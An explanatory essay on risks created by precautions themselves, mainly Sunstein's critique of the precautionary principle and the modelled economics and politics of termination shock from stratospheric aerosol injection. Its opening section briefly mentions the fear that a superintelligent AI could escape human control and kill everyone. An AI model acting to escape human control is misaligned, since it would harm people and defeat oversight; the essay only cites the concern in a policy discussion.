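# Catastrophic risks created by precaution itself in climate and AI policy

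## How a precaution can carry a catastrophic risk of its own

A precaution is a step people take against a harm that may never come. For example, a government might ban a chemical it suspects is harmful, keep a drug off the market until trials finish, or hold back a technology whose effects are still unknown. Most precautions have some drawbacks, do some good, and do only modest harm when they fail. In climate and AI policy, however, some of the dangers being discussed threaten a whole civilisation, and a precaution may carry a small chance of causing a catastrophe itself or of leaving people exposed to one they could have prevented.

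Solar geoengineering is the clearest climate example. It would cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight back into space, most likely with particles in the upper atmosphere, and its supporters see it as insurance against severe warming. But the particles would only offset the warming, and the greenhouse gases would remain in the atmosphere. If the programme stopped suddenly after some decades, much of the offset warming would return quickly, which climate scientists call termination shock. Refusing to develop the technology is also a precaution, but it would leave the world without this insurance if warming became severe.

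One proposed precaution in AI policy is to delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers think such a system could escape human control and kill everyone, so they want to delay it until someone knows how to make it safe. The delay would also postpone whatever the system could do against disease, pandemics or war, which would keep killing people in the meantime.

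### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm likely. Its weak form holds only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted this version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations summit in 1992. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) regards it as a truism, though a useful one. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps on global warming until it was certain to be a problem.

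Under the strong form, an activity must wait until someone has shown it to be safe. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature applied this rule to activities whose potential harms are not fully understood. Environmentalists at the 1998 Wingspread meeting placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A 1994 European conference on the seas had gone further, holding that if the worst case is bad enough, even a small doubt about safety is sufficient reason to stop the activity. Much regulation falls between the two forms, such as rules that require a margin of safety or the best available technology.

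The weak form of the precautionary principle can hardly mislead anyone, because it leaves open how much precaution to take and against what. The strong form causes problems because it requires precaution.

### Risks on both sides

Anyone who reduces one risk may raise another. Graham and Wiener (1995), in *Risk vs. Risk*, studied such choices under the name of risk-risk trade-offs, with cases from American medicine and regulation that ranged from oestrogen therapy to pesticides. The danger that a policy sets out to reduce is the target risk, and the danger that it raises along the way is the countervailing risk. Airbags are the textbook example. By 1997, according to figures that Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, takes from the American road-safety regulator, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. ("Iatrogenic" is the medical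 word for harm that comes from treatment.)

The airbag figures also show that the countervailing risk can fall on people other than those the measure protects. The book classifies countervailing risks partly by who bears them. Tumney's review, *Risk versus risk*, lists the book's four types as risk offset, transfer, substitution and transformation. The same people face the new risk in an offset or a substitution, while other people face it in a transfer or a transformation. The type of harm stays the same in an offset or a transfer and changes in a substitution or a transformation.

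None of this is a case against regulation, as the people who developed the idea made clear. Wiener thought that risk regulation over the previous three decades had almost certainly helped more than it had hurt. Whipple had earlier acknowledged, in *Redistributing Risk*, that many, if not most, safety measures work without conspicuously shifting risk. Countervailing risks are worth looking for and measuring, but the mere possibility of one doesn't settle whether a precaution is justified.

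The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had made a different argument in his letter *Trial Without Error* (1979). He had claimed that a society with no tolerance for risk runs the greatest risk of all, and many readers thought the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant refuted him. He answered that people learn safety through trial and error. Early models of any machine are unreliable, but engineers find out why they fail and make the next generation safer. A rule that permits no trial without a guarantee against error therefore prevents both the errors and the learning that comes from them. He thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test. Holding back also carries risk, because the old hazards that the new technology would have reduced stay in place.

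Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means trying to prevent harms before they occur, from resilience, which means keeping enough variety and spare resources to recover from harms that nobody foresaw. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he strongly favoured resilience. He preferred anticipation only when people can predict the danger well and know what to do about it, according to the sociologist James Short's summary of the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990).

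Short thought this went too far. Wildavsky had argued that new technologies must save more people than they harm, since society keeps getting safer even as new hazards arrive. Short objected that many of the "new" hazards were old ones that scientists had only just discovered, and that public health improved partly because governments had monitored it, which is anticipation. He also objected that vague future benefits will not comfort the people the errors harm.

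People cannot learn by trial and error from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), an essay Wildavsky wrote with a colleague for the *Public Interest*, accepts that people must anticipate difficulties from which they could not recover. It also warns that people can imagine unlimited evils, though only a limited number occur. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) similarly argues that the case for acting in advance is strongest for dangers that might end civilisation, because they are too rare to learn from and too destructive to wait for. He adds that the precautions might have catastrophic side effects too, and that somebody has to assess those as well.

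### Why the strong principle forbids everything

Sunstein turned these observations into a logical argument that the strong principle gives no guidance, rather than bad guidance. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that carries a plausible risk of serious harm, unless someone can show that the harm will not occur.
2. Leaving an activity alone carries such a risk, which is why people proposed to regulate it.
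3. Regulating the activity carries such a risk too. Regulation can take away benefits that keep people alive, push people towards substitutes with dangers of their own, or make people poorer and so less healthy.
4. Every compromise between regulating and leaving alone carries some risk of both kinds.
5. The principle therefore forbids every option, including inaction. Since people must take one of the options, it gives them no guidance.

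Most of the dispute is about step 3, which Sunstein supports with cases. Long testing of new medicines protects some patients from bad drugs but deprives others of good ones. Ground-level ozone harms health, but there is evidence that it also reduces skin cancer and cataracts.

Sunstein's most detailed case is arsenic in American drinking water. On the worst assumptions, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might have caused over a hundred deaths a year. Each year, the proposed limit of 10 would cost more than $200 million and might save as few as six lives. Some economists estimate that every $7 million of regulatory cost leads, through lower incomes, to one additional death. At that rate, the stricter limit could cause about thirty deaths a year. Other estimates run as high as $50 million per death, which would mean about four deaths a year, and Sunstein endorses none of these estimates.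 Some people also feared that small water companies would close, leaving families to dig private wells with even more arsenic. Because both limits could cause deaths, someone who looks only at the worst case of each has to reject both.

If the strong principle forbids everything, it is odd that so many people find it useful. Sunstein's explanation is that they notice only some of the risks. He lists five habits of mind behind this:

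- People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so a new danger weighs more with them than a benefit they never received.
- They tend to think nature benign and human intervention dangerous.
- They fear what comes easily to mind, so air travel worries them more than heat waves do.
- They attend to how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. In Sunstein's shorter essay *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) the example is the Washington sniper attacks of that year, when some people's precautions involved extra driving and probably raised their risk.
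- They look at one problem at a time and miss what a measure does to the rest of the system.

The precautionary principle seems clear when people overlook enough of the risks. People who look at different risks will draw different conclusions from it, which fits Europe's record of being stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

This diagnosis is plausible but less secure than the logical argument. The classic experiments on loss aversion had people price coffee mugs and chocolate bars, and applying the results to people who oppose nuclear power requires an inference about their motives. Graham and Wiener's explanation does not depend on bad reasoning. An agency whose legal mandate covers one risk will attend to that risk, and the people who suffer the side effects often have no say in its decisions. Each explanation is probably right in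 some cases. The remedy depends on which one applies, since better reasoning by officials will not help much if the law forbids them to consider a side effect.

Some defenders of the principle reply that officials are shortsighted and undervalue the environment, so a rule deliberately tilted toward protecting it brings them closer to the right answer. Sunstein accepts that this sometimes works, but environmental values can lie on both sides of a dispute, as they do over nuclear power. Defenders also argue that some dangers, such as global warming, are much greater than the dangers of acting against them. Sunstein says this may well be true, but anyone who argues this way is already weighing risks against each other, which the strong principle was supposed to make unnecessary.

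A third way out is to raise the threshold in step 1, which Sunstein set very low, requiring little more than that the harm be scientifically plausible. If only catastrophes count, delays to ordinary medicines and thirty statistical deaths from the cost of clean water no longer qualify, and the principle forbids some options while permitting others. Sunstein (2005) moved in this direction himself in *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, with an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. It rests on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The paralysis argument therefore loses most of its force against a principle that covers only catastrophes, except where both sides of the choice risk catastrophe, as they seem to in the climate and AI cases.

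### Fat tails

A good reason to treat catastrophes separately is that, for some dangers, unlikely outcomes account for much of the expected harm. This depends on the tail of the probability distribution, the part that covers extreme outcomes. In a fat tail, probability falls so slowly as outcomes get more extreme that these outcomes can dominate the average, while in a thin tail it falls so fast that one can usually ignore them.

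In *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, Martin Weitzman (2011) compared two probability curves for climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. One curve was fat-tailed (a power law) and the other was thin-tailed (the normal, or bell, curve), and he fitted them to give the same probability of moderate warming.

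| Chance of warming of at least | Fat tail | Thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | about 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | about 1 in 3 billion |

Up to 4.5°C the fat-tailed and thin-tailed curves give the same answers, so evidence about moderate warming could not easily show which is right. At 10°C their probabilities differ by a factor of 20,000. Under the fat tail, each doubling of the warming makes it only about eight times less likely. If the damage grows more than eightfold with each doubling, extreme warming adds more to the expected loss than moderate warming does, and it adds more the more extreme it is. Weitzman's *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) describes this as a race between falling probabilities and rising damages. Under the thin tail, going from 6°C to 12°C cuts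 the probability by a factor of tens of millions, and damages would have to rise by a similar factor to keep up. Weitzman's numbers illustrate how much the choice of curve matters, but they are not evidence that the fat-tailed one is right, and he himself asks how anyone would know.

Supporters of strong climate policy use fat tails to argue that society should pay a lot to avoid extreme warming that will probably never happen. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) took this argument to the point where ordinary cost-benefit analysis may fail. Supporters of AI precaution similarly argue that when nobody can set an upper limit on the harm, even a small probability of disaster should outweigh large and likely benefits.

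Supporters of both arguments consider the tail of the danger that worries them, but the precaution may also have a fat tail. Even with better mathematics, a government that considers only the danger's tail makes the mistake Sunstein described.

### Three ways from a precaution to a catastrophe

A precaution can create a danger or increase an existing one, which Sunstein calls a "substitute risk." For example, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A worldwide ban on AI would need enforcement, and a power strong enough to enforce it could itself be dangerous.

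With forgone protection, the precaution leaves people exposed to an existing danger that the forbidden technology would have reduced, rather than creating a new one. Sunstein calls this a loss of "opportunity benefits", and his standard example is a medicine that arrives years late. Refusing solar geoengineering could have this effect if warming turned out to be severe, as could delaying a superintelligence that would have cured diseases or prevented pandemics. The harm is easy to overlook because the deaths have a familiar cause and nobody connects them with the precaution. It is also easy to exaggerate because it depends on what an untried technology would have achieved.

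The third route is a hidden danger that builds up while the precaution works and is released when the precaution ends. Putting out every small forest fire, for example, lets dead wood accumulate until one fire burns out of control. Wildavsky wrote that a system whose parts never face risk loses the ability to adapt to new dangers. In the 1979 letter he added that heavy investment in prevention makes significant harm less likely but raises the chance that any harm that gets through will be catastrophic. Termination shock has this structure, and perhaps a pause in AI development does too, if unused hardware and methods pile up during the pause and capability jumps when it ends.

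These three kinds of risk are worth distinguishing mainly because they call for different responses. When a precaution has added a new hazard, ending the precaution will usually remove it. When a ban has withheld protection, lifting the ban lets the protection begin, but does nothing for those who died waiting. When a precaution has hidden a danger, ending it suddenly sets off the harm, so it may be sensible to continue the precaution and wind it down slowly, even if policymakers regret having started it. A single policy can carry more than one of these risks, and a halt to AI could conceivably carry all three.

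Nearly every precaution costs money, growth or convenience, but these losses can be very large without being catastrophic, because a society can recover from them. Sunstein counts cost as a risk to life, as the arsenic case shows, which is fair for his purpose of showing that a principle with a low threshold forbids everything. Wiener separates countervailing risks from deaths caused by lower incomes, and this approach is better for catastrophes. Even at one death for every $7 million spent, the most pessimistic estimate Sunstein cites, a precaution would have to cost $7 trillion before its expense alone killed a million people. A cheaper precaution may be wasteful, and there may be good reason to reject it, but its cost does not make it a catastrophic risk.

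## Stopping stratospheric aerosol injection suddenly

Stratospheric aerosol injection is the most studied form of solar geoengineering. Aircraft would spray sulphur dioxide or another reflective material into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, and would have to keep spraying for as long as people wanted the cooling. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) cites engineering estimates of a few billion dollars a year for an early programme and $10 to $20 billion a year at full scale, a small fraction of what it would cost to stop using fossil fuels. The worry is that if the spraying stopped suddenly, the warming it had been offsetting would return quickly, an effect called termination shock.

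### How masked warming returns

The particles stay in the stratosphere for one to two years, while carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If emissions continue during the programme, operators have to spray more and more to hold the temperature steady, and the particles mask a growing amount of warming.

If the spraying then stops, the particles settle out over the next year or two, and the sunlight they had reflected reaches the surface again. The carbon dioxide is still there, so the Earth takes in more energy than it gives off. Most of the masked warming returns over several years. Air and land could warm within months on their own, but they share their heat with the upper ocean, which takes years to warm. The deep ocean warms over centuries and delays only a small remainder.

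Volcanic eruptions show how fast the climate responds to aerosols in the stratosphere. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about 0.5°C over the next two years.

As an example, take a programme that masks 1°C on the day it stops. Assume that the particles decline with a time constant of one year, meaning that about 63% of them have fallen out after a year, and that the surface and upper ocean adjust with a time constant of four years. Assume also that a tenth of the masked warming depends on the deep ocean and does not return for decades. These are round numbers of the kind that simple climate models use. The warming that has returned after *t* years, in °C, is then

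0.9 × [1 − (4e^(−t/4) − e^(−t)) ÷ 3]

| Years after the spraying stops | Warming returned | Share of the masked 1°C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08°C | 8% |
| 2 | 0.21°C | 21% |
| 5 | 0.56°C | 56% |
| 10 | 0.80°C | 80% |

Warming of 0.8°C in ten years is a little over three times the recent rate of roughly 0.25°C per decade. Temperatures rise fastest in the second and third years after injection stops, at about 0.14°C a year, more than five times the recent rate. Any warming from new emissions would add to this.

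Warming tends to return sooner in larger climate models. *Economic assessment of SRM under socio-political and geophysical tipping dynamics* (Estrada, Bastien-Olvera and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the masked warming returns within five to eight years. (SRM stands for solar radiation modification, another name for solar geoengineering.) If 1°C had been masked, temperatures would rise by 0.13 to 0.2°C a year, or five to eight times the present rate. Warming returns sooner in these models partly because modellers often switch the cooling off instantly, whereas real particles would take a year or more to fall.

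In the worked example, the size of the shock depends on how much warming the particles were masking. Every figure in the table would double if they had masked 2°C. If they had masked only 0.1°C, less than a tenth of a degree would return in ten years, which people could hardly tell apart from ordinary variation. Only 8% of the warming returns in the first year, so restarting the spraying within a few months would prevent nearly all of it.

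### What modellers have found

Early simulations of geoengineering compared one steady climate with another, so they could not show the effects of a sudden stop. In 2007, Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira simulated a future in which carbon dioxide emissions continued and geoengineering offset the warming, then removed the geoengineering. Estrada and colleagues report that the simulated climate then warmed at 10 to 20 times the twentieth-century rate. In 2009, Ross and Matthews used a simpler model that they could run under many assumptions, and found warming of between 0.13 and 0.76°C in a year. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The termination shock would therefore be worst if the climate responds strongly, which is also when warming would be worst and people would most want to have started spraying.

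Any single climate model can have its own errors, so Andy Jones and colleagues (2013) compared eleven. In each model, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year for fifty years while the modellers reduced incoming sunlight just enough to cancel the warming. They then restored the sunlight. Temperatures rose quickly in all eleven models, and fastest over land and at high latitudes. Global rainfall increased and sea ice shrank. The models differed on where rainfall would change and whether plants would grow faster or slower, so the experiment is better evidence about temperature than about harvests.

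The simulated scenario was severe. Carbon dioxide grew by 1% a year for 50 years, a total rise of almost two thirds, and the programme offset all of the resulting warming until it stopped and was never restarted. Modellers choose such cases because a large signal is easy to measure, but the results are of little use for predicting what would happen if the programme were smaller or somebody resumed it.

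The speed of warming matters to wildlife because species may have to move to stay at the same temperature. Christopher Trisos and colleagues (2018) calculated how fast species would have to move in simulations where a programme begins in 2020, sprays 5 million tons of sulphur dioxide a year against a background of moderate emissions, and stops abruptly in 2070. After the stop, the median speed was more than 10 kilometres a year over both land and sea. In the places richest in species, it was more than double the speed under recent or projected climate change. Many plants and animals cannot move that fast. In some grasslands and forests, species would also have to move in different directions to find suitable temperatures and suitable rainfall. In the simulations, however, the spraying benefited wildlife while it lasted, by bringing the speeds on land in the places richest in species close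 to zero.

A newer experiment separates the effect of stopping from the effect of the particles' short lifetime. In *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention*, Tanaka, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared solar geoengineering with two ways of removing greenhouse gases from the air. In a simple climate model, they started all three in 2040, matched their effects on the Earth's energy balance, and phased out one at a time over five years, beginning in 2050, 2060 or 2070.

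In the model, temperatures rebounded fastest when solar geoengineering stopped, and all of the cooling was lost within a few years. All the warming also returned when methane removal stopped, but more slowly, because methane takes about twelve years to build up again. When carbon dioxide removal stopped, temperatures rose moderately and some of the cooling remained, because the carbon was assumed to be permanently stored.

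### Whether the spraying would stay off

Climate models assume that the programme stops and never restarts. Parker and Irvine (2018) questioned that assumption in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*. According to McSweeney (2018), in *Solar geoengineering*, they concluded that people had "significantly overestimated" the risk. Parker and Irvine distinguish forced termination, in which an attack, a war or a natural disaster knocks out the equipment, from elective termination, in which the operators could continue but decide to stop.

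Parker and Irvine's main point about forced termination is that its effects would be delayed, because particles already in the stratosphere keep reflecting sunlight for a while. A termination shock would therefore occur only if something stopped the spraying and then everybody failed to restart it for months. Governments could make that unlikely by spreading the equipment over several countries, keeping spare aircraft, and guarding the sites as they guard power plants or military bases. Parker and Irvine expect that, with spare equipment and an agreement among just a few powerful countries, the system would withstand all but the most extreme catastrophes.

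They do not expect money to be the obstacle either, because world output would have to fall by more than 90% before the spraying cost the twenty largest economies over 1% of their remaining output.

In an elective termination, the people deciding would know the consequences and have a strong motive to avoid them. If many countries could keep the programme going, no single country could end it. A government that wanted to end the programme safely could wind it down slowly. Parker and Irvine suggest taking fifty years for each degree of cooling, which would add 0.2°C of warming per decade. That is slightly less than the current rate of warming, but it would come on top of warming from emissions if those had not stopped.

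The political theorist Catriona McKinnon, in *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, replies that these "relatively simple" measures require governments and companies to trust one another for decades, perhaps centuries. (Pangloss is the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.) She goes through the measures in turn:

- Spreading the equipment helps only if each country has a complete system. If one country makes the drones, another the nozzles and a third the sulphur compounds, an earthquake in any of them stops everything.
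- Spare equipment held by one country, or a small club, would give its owners immense power. Others would build their own, and each would have a reason to sabotage its rivals in order to control the world's temperature.
- A power plant stays in one place, but a fleet of drones or ships does not. Its factories and supply chains need guarding too, and somebody whom all sides trust would have to inspect the defences.

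She also rejects the argument that governments would restart the spraying because they could afford to. They could have afforded to cut emissions decades ago and mostly did not. In her view, planners facing a massive loss through a well-understood mechanism have no right to assume that everyone will cooperate.

McKinnon is right that spare equipment is a political problem as well as an engineering one, but her comparison with emissions is less convincing. Cutting emissions costs a great deal, and most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Restarting the spraying would cost little and would prevent harm to the country doing it within a few years, so governments that fail to cut emissions might well manage to restart it. The sabotage scenario has a similar problem, because a country that destroys a rival's fleet to take over has a strong reason to start its own planes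 at once. A shock would follow only if the fighting kept all the fleets on the ground.

Parker and Irvine's argument also does not rule out some deliberate stops. Hartzmark and Shue mention stops prompted by damage to monsoons or the ozone layer, or by a weather disaster that the public blames, rightly or wrongly, on the programme. In such cases the government might believe that continuing was more dangerous than stopping.

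Nobody has ever run a stratospheric aerosol injection programme, so neither side can cite a record of failures. But even a small yearly chance of a sudden and permanent stop adds up over a long programme. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of at least one such stop in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Estrada and colleagues calculate that over a century, a yearly chance of 0.1% gives about 10%, 0.5% gives almost 40%, and 1% gives nearly two in three. Some researchers expect a programme to last for several centuries if the world relies on machines to remove carbon dioxide from the air. Parker and Irvine's argument therefore depends on the system recovering from nearly every disruption over a very long time, not just most of them.

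### When another disaster stops the spraying

Spraying cannot restart quickly if the event that stopped it has also crippled everyone who could resume it. Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described this in 2013 as a double catastrophe, in which a nuclear war or a severe pandemic disrupts the programme and the survivors then also have to cope with rapid warming.

In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2021) examined how stratospheric aerosol injection could contribute to a global catastrophe, which they define as the loss of 10 to 25% of the world's population together with the disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They found no known ecological side effect that came close to causing such a catastrophe, though they could not rule out an unknown one that would. They also thought the programme was unlikely to trigger another catastrophe, with large-scale conflict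 the only plausible exception. Their greatest concern was latent risk, a danger that lies dormant under one set of conditions and becomes active under another, because a programme that masked a lot of warming would make almost any other global disaster worse.

In a later version of the study, Tang and Kemp (2024) give the example of a solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859, which could reach the Earth in less than a day. Today, such a storm would probably cause widespread power failures lasting at least several months, perhaps years. Aircraft and satellite navigation are especially vulnerable. The outage could therefore last longer than the delay that Parker and Irvine rely on, and the storm could affect the spare fleets at the same time as the working ones. Tang and Kemp add that nobody had yet studied how a solar storm would affect a spraying programme, so this way of stopping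 it suddenly is plausible, but its probability has not been estimated.

A large volcanic eruption would add its own cooling particles, so the operators would have to cut back the spraying within weeks, and perhaps increase it in the opposite hemisphere to keep the hemispheres in balance. They would have to agree on this while the eruption was disrupting trade and transport. Tang and Kemp think the direct danger is modest and worry more about the disputes an eruption could start.

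The philosopher John Halstead, who called termination shock an overstated risk in 2018, replies that the disaster would have to be extraordinarily specific, keeping every suitable plane and balloon on the ground, or stopping all production of the particles, for months. He points out that some equally specific disaster could halt fertiliser production, and hardly anyone counts that among the greatest dangers facing humanity. He thinks the real difficulty is governing a programme for so long, and he expects this to discourage countries from starting one.

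Halstead's reply addresses accidents and local attacks well, but it is weaker for nuclear war, which could destroy airfields, factories and governments together without targeting the programme specifically. The programme would not have made such a war much more likely, but it would have increased the death toll by an amount that depends on how much warming it had masked. Survivors would barely notice the return of 0.3°C amid everything else, but 2°C within a decade could ruin harvests when they had no trade or stored food to fall back on.

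The two sides nearly agree about small programmes. Tang and Kemp say that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, and Parker and Irvine say that losing less than 0.1°C of cooling would cause no significant shock. The two sides disagree about large programmes, and about whether a small one would stay small while emissions continued.

### What a possible stop does to the economic case

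*The Economics (or Lack Thereof) of Aerosol Geoengineering* (2011), by Marlos Goes, Nancy Tuana and Klaus Keller, examined whether the cooling is worth the risk. It assumed that the world would use aerosols instead of cutting carbon dioxide, that it might later abandon them, and that damage grows with the speed of warming as well as its amount. Under a wide range of assumptions about the chance of abandonment and the side effects of the particles, the policy did more economic harm than good. Eric Bickel and Shubham Agrawal later re-examined the model and changed the conditions under which people would use geoengineering. Geoengineering then passed the cost-benefit test in many of the cases where it had failed. The pessimistic result therefore depended heavily on the assumption that aerosols would completely replace emissions cuts.

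Estrada and colleagues give the speed of warming an even larger role. They treat 0.015°C a year as the fastest safe rate and assume that faster warming can trigger a catastrophe, such as the collapse of a major ocean current. The probability of catastrophe is 50% at 0.12°C a year, eight times the safe rate, and around that point it rises steeply as warming speeds up. A catastrophe would cost a quarter of world output if total warming had reached 3°C, and much more at higher temperatures. Once the probability rises, it stays up for the rest of the century.

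The steepness matters a lot, as the 1°C example shows. If the masked degree returns evenly over five years, leaving out warming from new emissions, Estrada and colleagues' formula makes catastrophe almost certain. The probability falls to about 66% if the return takes eight years and about 6.5% if it takes ten. Nobody knows the climate's thresholds precisely enough to justify such a large drop over two years, and Estrada and colleagues call this part of their calibration speculative. When they varied both the threshold and the steepness, a return within five years still led to large losses in most cases if emissions continued unchecked.

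Estrada and colleagues compared an aerosol injection programme starting in 2020 with a world of very high emissions and no geoengineering. A programme that never fails cuts the present value of climate damage by 55%, from $868 trillion to $393 trillion. If it stops in 2030, when it is masking only about 0.4°C of warming, damage is about $1,000 trillion, 15% more than with no programme. If it stops in 2050, with 1°C masked, damage is about $3,700 trillion, more than four times as much as with no programme. The 2050 figure assumes that the warming returns over fifteen years rather than abruptly, to represent an attempt at a managed wind-down. Emissions continue during those years, so the warming that returns grows from 1°C to 1.5°C.

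When nobody cuts emissions, geoengineering is worthwhile in their model only if the yearly chance of failure is below about 0.5%. The limit rises to as high as 4.5% if the operators can spread the return of the warming over twenty years. A failure chance of about 3% a year does more harm than a higher one, because a very unreliable programme tends to break down before it has masked much warming, while a fairly reliable one tends to last long enough for a dangerous amount to build up.

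Cutting emissions affects whether geoengineering makes things worse more than anything else does. Estrada and colleagues tested every combination of a yearly failure chance from 0 to 10% and a return time from 1 to 20 years, and recorded how often geoengineering made things worse on average.

| Emissions policy | Harmful combinations with 0.3°C of cooling | Harmful combinations with 2°C of cooling |
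|---|---|---|
| Strong cuts from 2030 | 9.7% | 59.4% |
| No cuts | 25.7% | 95.9% |

These percentages show that a little cooling alongside strong emissions cuts is much safer than a lot of cooling without such cuts. They are not probabilities, because they give a 10% annual chance of failure the same weight as a 0.1% chance.

Estrada and colleagues also fix the chance of failure in advance, so it does not fall as the stakes rise. Parker and Irvine instead expect governments to take more care as the danger grows, as they have with aviation and nuclear power. Estrada and colleagues answer that governments would turn to geoengineering only after failing to cooperate on emissions, and that the same governments would probably run it badly. Their results give some support to campaigners who want governments to agree never to use the technology. But the link between the two failures is an assumption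 about politics that the model does not test.

Hartzmark and Shue reach a more favourable result, although they make several pessimistic assumptions of their own. In their model, a vulnerable country, or a group of countries acting before it does, starts spraying when warming reaches 2°C and holds the temperature there. Every year the programme has a 0.5% chance of stopping, and once stopped it never restarts. A stop permanently destroys part of the economy's productivity, in addition to the ordinary damage from the warming that returns. The share lost grows with the masked warming, *E*, and equals 1 − exp(−0.0498 × *E*^2.5).

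| Carbon dioxide in the air | Masked warming | Permanent loss of productivity after a stop |
|---|---|---|
| 600 parts per million | 0.53°C | 1.0% |
| 700 parts per million | 1.04°C | 5.4% |
| 800 parts per million | 1.48°C | 12.5% |

Doubling the warming masked by the aerosols from about half a degree to one degree makes the loss from a sudden stop about five times as large. Hartzmark and Shue call the masked warming an "ecological debt", and in their model a programme that started recently has built up very little of it.

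With these numbers, the world is slightly better off with geoengineering than without it. The gain is worth 0.015% of consumption measured from today, when any spraying is still far off, and 0.19% measured from the moment spraying begins. Doubling the productivity loss at 800 parts per million, to 25%, shrinks the gain but doesn't eliminate it.

A rough calculation shows why the programme's benefits exceed its expected losses. At 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, a permanent loss of 5.4% of output, discounted at the paper's rate of 2% a year, is worth about 2.7 years of output. A 0.5% annual chance of that loss therefore costs about 1.3% of output a year. Holding the temperature at 2°C instead of 3°C saves about 2.2% of output a year in ordinary climate damage. In the full model, which gives large losses more weight, this advantage disappears once carbon dioxide passes 831 parts per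 million.

The result depends on how the loss is spread between small and large amounts of masked warming. Hartzmark and Shue also tried a curve with the same 12.5% loss at 800 parts per million but larger losses below it. With this curve, the world is better off without geoengineering if programmes last only 25 years on average. They have no measurements that show which curve is right. They also leave out any harm the particles do during spraying, which makes geoengineering look better than it should if a programme stops because of its side effects.

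Both models include a 0.5% chance of failure each year. At that rate, Estrada and colleagues find geoengineering without emissions cuts borderline acceptable, while Hartzmark and Shue still find a gain. Much of the difference comes from their estimates of the damage a sudden stop would do. If 1°C of warming is masked, Hartzmark and Shue's formula gives a loss of about 5%, however fast the warming returns. If total warming is 3°C and the masked degree returns over eight years, Estrada and colleagues' formula gives a 66% chance of losing a quarter of world output, an average loss of about 16%. A better estimate of the cost of the planes would help resolve this disagreement less than better evidence on whether rapid warming is much more dangerous than the same warming spread over decades.

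Hartzmark and Shue also calculated the chance that the world lowers carbon dioxide enough to stop the spraying safely before the programme fails. Starting from 650 parts per million, the chance is 47% if neither cheap fusion power nor cheap carbon removal is yet available, and only 64% if both are. Even removing 15 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year at no cost, as they generously assume, lowers the concentration by less than 2 parts per million a year. Returning to 512 parts per million, the level at which the spraying began, would take about 72 years with no new emissions, and the programme could fail in any of those years.

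## Refusing solar geoengineering altogether

Termination shock cannot happen if nobody ever starts spraying, and many opponents of solar geoengineering want governments to rule the technology out for good. The campaigner Mary Church (2026) reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that in April 2026 the Council of the European Union asked for full application of the precautionary principle to solar geoengineering and a moratorium on its use.

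Supporters also appeal to precaution, but they are guarding against the risks of warming rather than the risks of spraying that worry opponents. In *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, the lawyers Davies and Vinders (2025) point out that scientists first proposed geoengineering as a precaution. Those scientists hoped nobody would need it, but wanted it ready in case the world faced a climate catastrophe worse than the risks of intervening.

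### The proposed non-use agreement

In 2022 more than 60 senior climate scientists and governance scholars began a campaign for an international treaty against the technology, which one of them, the geographer Mike Hulme, announced in *International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*. The proposal itself comes from Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022), in *Solar geoengineering: The case for an international non-use agreement*. Governments that signed would commit themselves to five things:

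- They would stop their funding agencies from paying for development of the technology, at home or through international bodies.
- They would ban outdoor experiments on their territory.
- They would refuse patents on it, including patents on supporting equipment such as converted aircraft.
- They would not use the technology even if somebody else developed it.
- They would oppose its acceptance as a policy option in international institutions, including in the reports of the UN's climate science panel.

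The agreement would allow ordinary climate and atmospheric research to continue. Biermann and colleagues point out that bans on biological and chemical weapons have not held back legitimate biology or chemistry. The agreement would bind only the countries that signed it, but Biermann and colleagues expect a broad coalition to deter funders and companies elsewhere too. They leave open whether the ban should be permanent.

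Biermann and colleagues reject solar geoengineering mainly for political reasons. Somebody would have to decide how much to cool the planet, where to spray, for how long, and who should compensate the people it harmed. The effects would differ between regions, and the poorest countries would be least able to cope with a mistake, so Biermann and colleagues think those countries would need a collective veto. They see no institution that could provide one. The UN General Assembly cannot enforce its decisions, and the Security Council cannot act against its five permanent members. Powerful countries would probably not accept one vote per country on a technology they had built.

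Opponents of solar geoengineering fear that the promise of cheap cooling would give energy companies and oil-dependent governments a new argument for delaying emissions cuts. They also doubt that research could establish its effects before someone used it at full scale.

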